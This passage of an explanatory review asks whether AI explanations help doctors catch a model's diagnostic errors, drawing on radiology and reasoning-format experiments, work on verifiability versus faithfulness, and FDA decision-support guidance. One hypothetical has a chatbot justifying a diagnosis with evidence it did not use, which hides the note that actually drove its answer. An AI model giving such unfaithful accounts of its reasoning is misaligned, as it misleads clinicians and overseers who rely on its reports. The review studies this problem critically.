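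Better advice may account for part of the gain. GPT-4 gave one more right answer in 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked only for a diagnosis. That answer would add nearly 5 points to radiologists' accuracy if they followed it and would otherwise have missed the case. The researchers tried to remove the difference in advice in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step explanations still came out ahead of both other formats. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. Accuracy that high implies that nearly all the remaining cases came with right advice, so this second check provides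 little evidence about how well the radiologists caught errors.

The ranked list was the least effective format for helping radiologists reject a wrong first diagnosis, even though it offered alternatives. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one was second on the list. Even so, radiologists usually chose the first. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. All three groups rated the advice about equally helpful, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown the difference.

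The study is good evidence that the format of advice matters, but weaker evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps doctors catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased response often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse. Showing them the model's chain of thought before another attempt didn't reduce this effect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

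### The format people prefer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared people's preferences for different solution formats with their ability to find mistakes. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or general knowledge, each in six formats. The researchers put a single mistake into some of the texts and asked participants to identify the wrong step or say that there was no error.

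| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct texts | Mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without worked steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

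Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer reasoning that is planned or split into smaller problems, but check plain reasoning better. Some of these findings rest on very small numbers. The plan beat plain reasoning by 13 votes to 11. Each person judged only one text per format, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also thought the format with smaller problems was best for locating errors. Lim and colleagues present this as a misjudgement because of the false alarms, but participants located 90.5% of the mistakes in that format, so their view wasn't far wrong.

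Participants located 57.1% of the mistakes in the plan and 95.5% in plain reasoning, a gap too large to dismiss in this way. But the format may not be the only cause. The mistakes weren't identical across formats, and each participant saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could reveal the error in another. The task was also easier than the doctor's in one respect, because the errors were in the written steps, whereas a wrong diagnosis can follow from a list of true statements.

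*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents an explanation format designed for checking solutions. The format splits each solution into self-contained steps, labels the goal and premises of each, and lets users click to see which earlier steps each step relies on. Eighty people recruited online judged four solutions to school mathematics problems, two of them wrong, in either this format or ordinary step-by-step text. They rated the new format as more useful and easier to use, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly with it and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The new explanations were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the structure.

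### Evidence for an answer and the cause of it

None of these experiments measured whether the explanations were faithful, but faithfulness may not be what matters most for a single decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with an isolated decision mainly by letting the person verify the answer. Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to do this.

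Suppose the triage note led the chatbot to diagnose a heart attack in the bus driver, but the chatbot justified its answer by saying that his electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, showed a typical pattern of damage. This explanation is unfaithful, because the chatbot didn't get its answer from the recording. But the doctor can check the recording, and if the pattern isn't there, she has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. A claim about what a guideline recommends can help in the same way if she checks the guideline.

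Now suppose the chatbot faithfully reports that many small details of the case together made a heart attack seem more likely than a dissection. She can't check that against anything at the bedside. A complete account of the model's activations would be even more faithful, but it would take her far longer to verify than the diagnosis.

The doctor needs the electrocardiogram to choose a treatment because it is evidence about the patient. The triage note matters too, as the cause of the model's output, because she could count the nurse's judgement twice. If the nurse suspected a heart attack and the chatbot's answer is also "heart attack", the doctor may think that two judgements agree, even if the chatbot got its answer from the nurse's note. Checking the stated evidence won't reveal this when every statement is true. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations can help people learn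 over time what a system is good at, which matters to a hospital that will use the same chatbot on thousands of patients.

### What the FDA asks software to show

American law makes independent checking part of the test for whether some medical software counts as a medical device. Under a law passed in 2016, software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the developer intends it to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

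- its purpose, and the professionals and patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs as input, and how good that information must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The guidance isn't binding, and software that fails a criterion isn't banned but remains a device under the FDA's oversight. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however good its explanations are, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A product sold for diagnosing sudden chest pain in an emergency department would probably fail for this reason. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation for developers,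 gives the similar example of software that checks test results for possible heart attacks. A tool like the one in the radiology experiment would fail a different criterion, because it analyses medical images.

In its guidance, the FDA mostly wants software to show evidence for its recommendations. One of its examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline, and identifies expected information missing from the record. A professional could check all of this. The FDA also says it helps to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient. In a program that follows the guideline's rules, the match with the guideline is both the evidence for the recommendation and its cause. But a language model can describe the same match after reaching its answer in some other way.

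The guidance partly addresses causes because it calls for the software to identify the inputs used to generate a recommendation. A chatbot that relied on the triage note but listed only the symptoms would fail to do this. Case-based probing could test whether the listed inputs are the ones that changed the output, but the guidance doesn't include such a test in the evidence it recommends for the fourth criterion.

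A larger difficulty is that the criterion concerns what a professional can review, and people often don't review what they can. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They could check every suggestion against the images. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably made the readers less wary.

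The FDA calls this tendency automation bias and advises developers to put the most relevant information first so as not to overwhelm the reader. But its third criterion requires software to support a professional's judgement without directing it, which favours lists of options over a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when GPT-4 gave them a ranked list. One experiment with an old model is a weak basis for changing the rule, but it is a reason not to assume that doctors given a list will think for themselves.

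According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Developers would have to include wrong recommendations in the test and report how many of them the professionals accepted, separately from how many right ones they accepted. Asking professionals whether they understood the explanation wouldn't be enough, because such ratings had little to do with people's judgements in these experiments.
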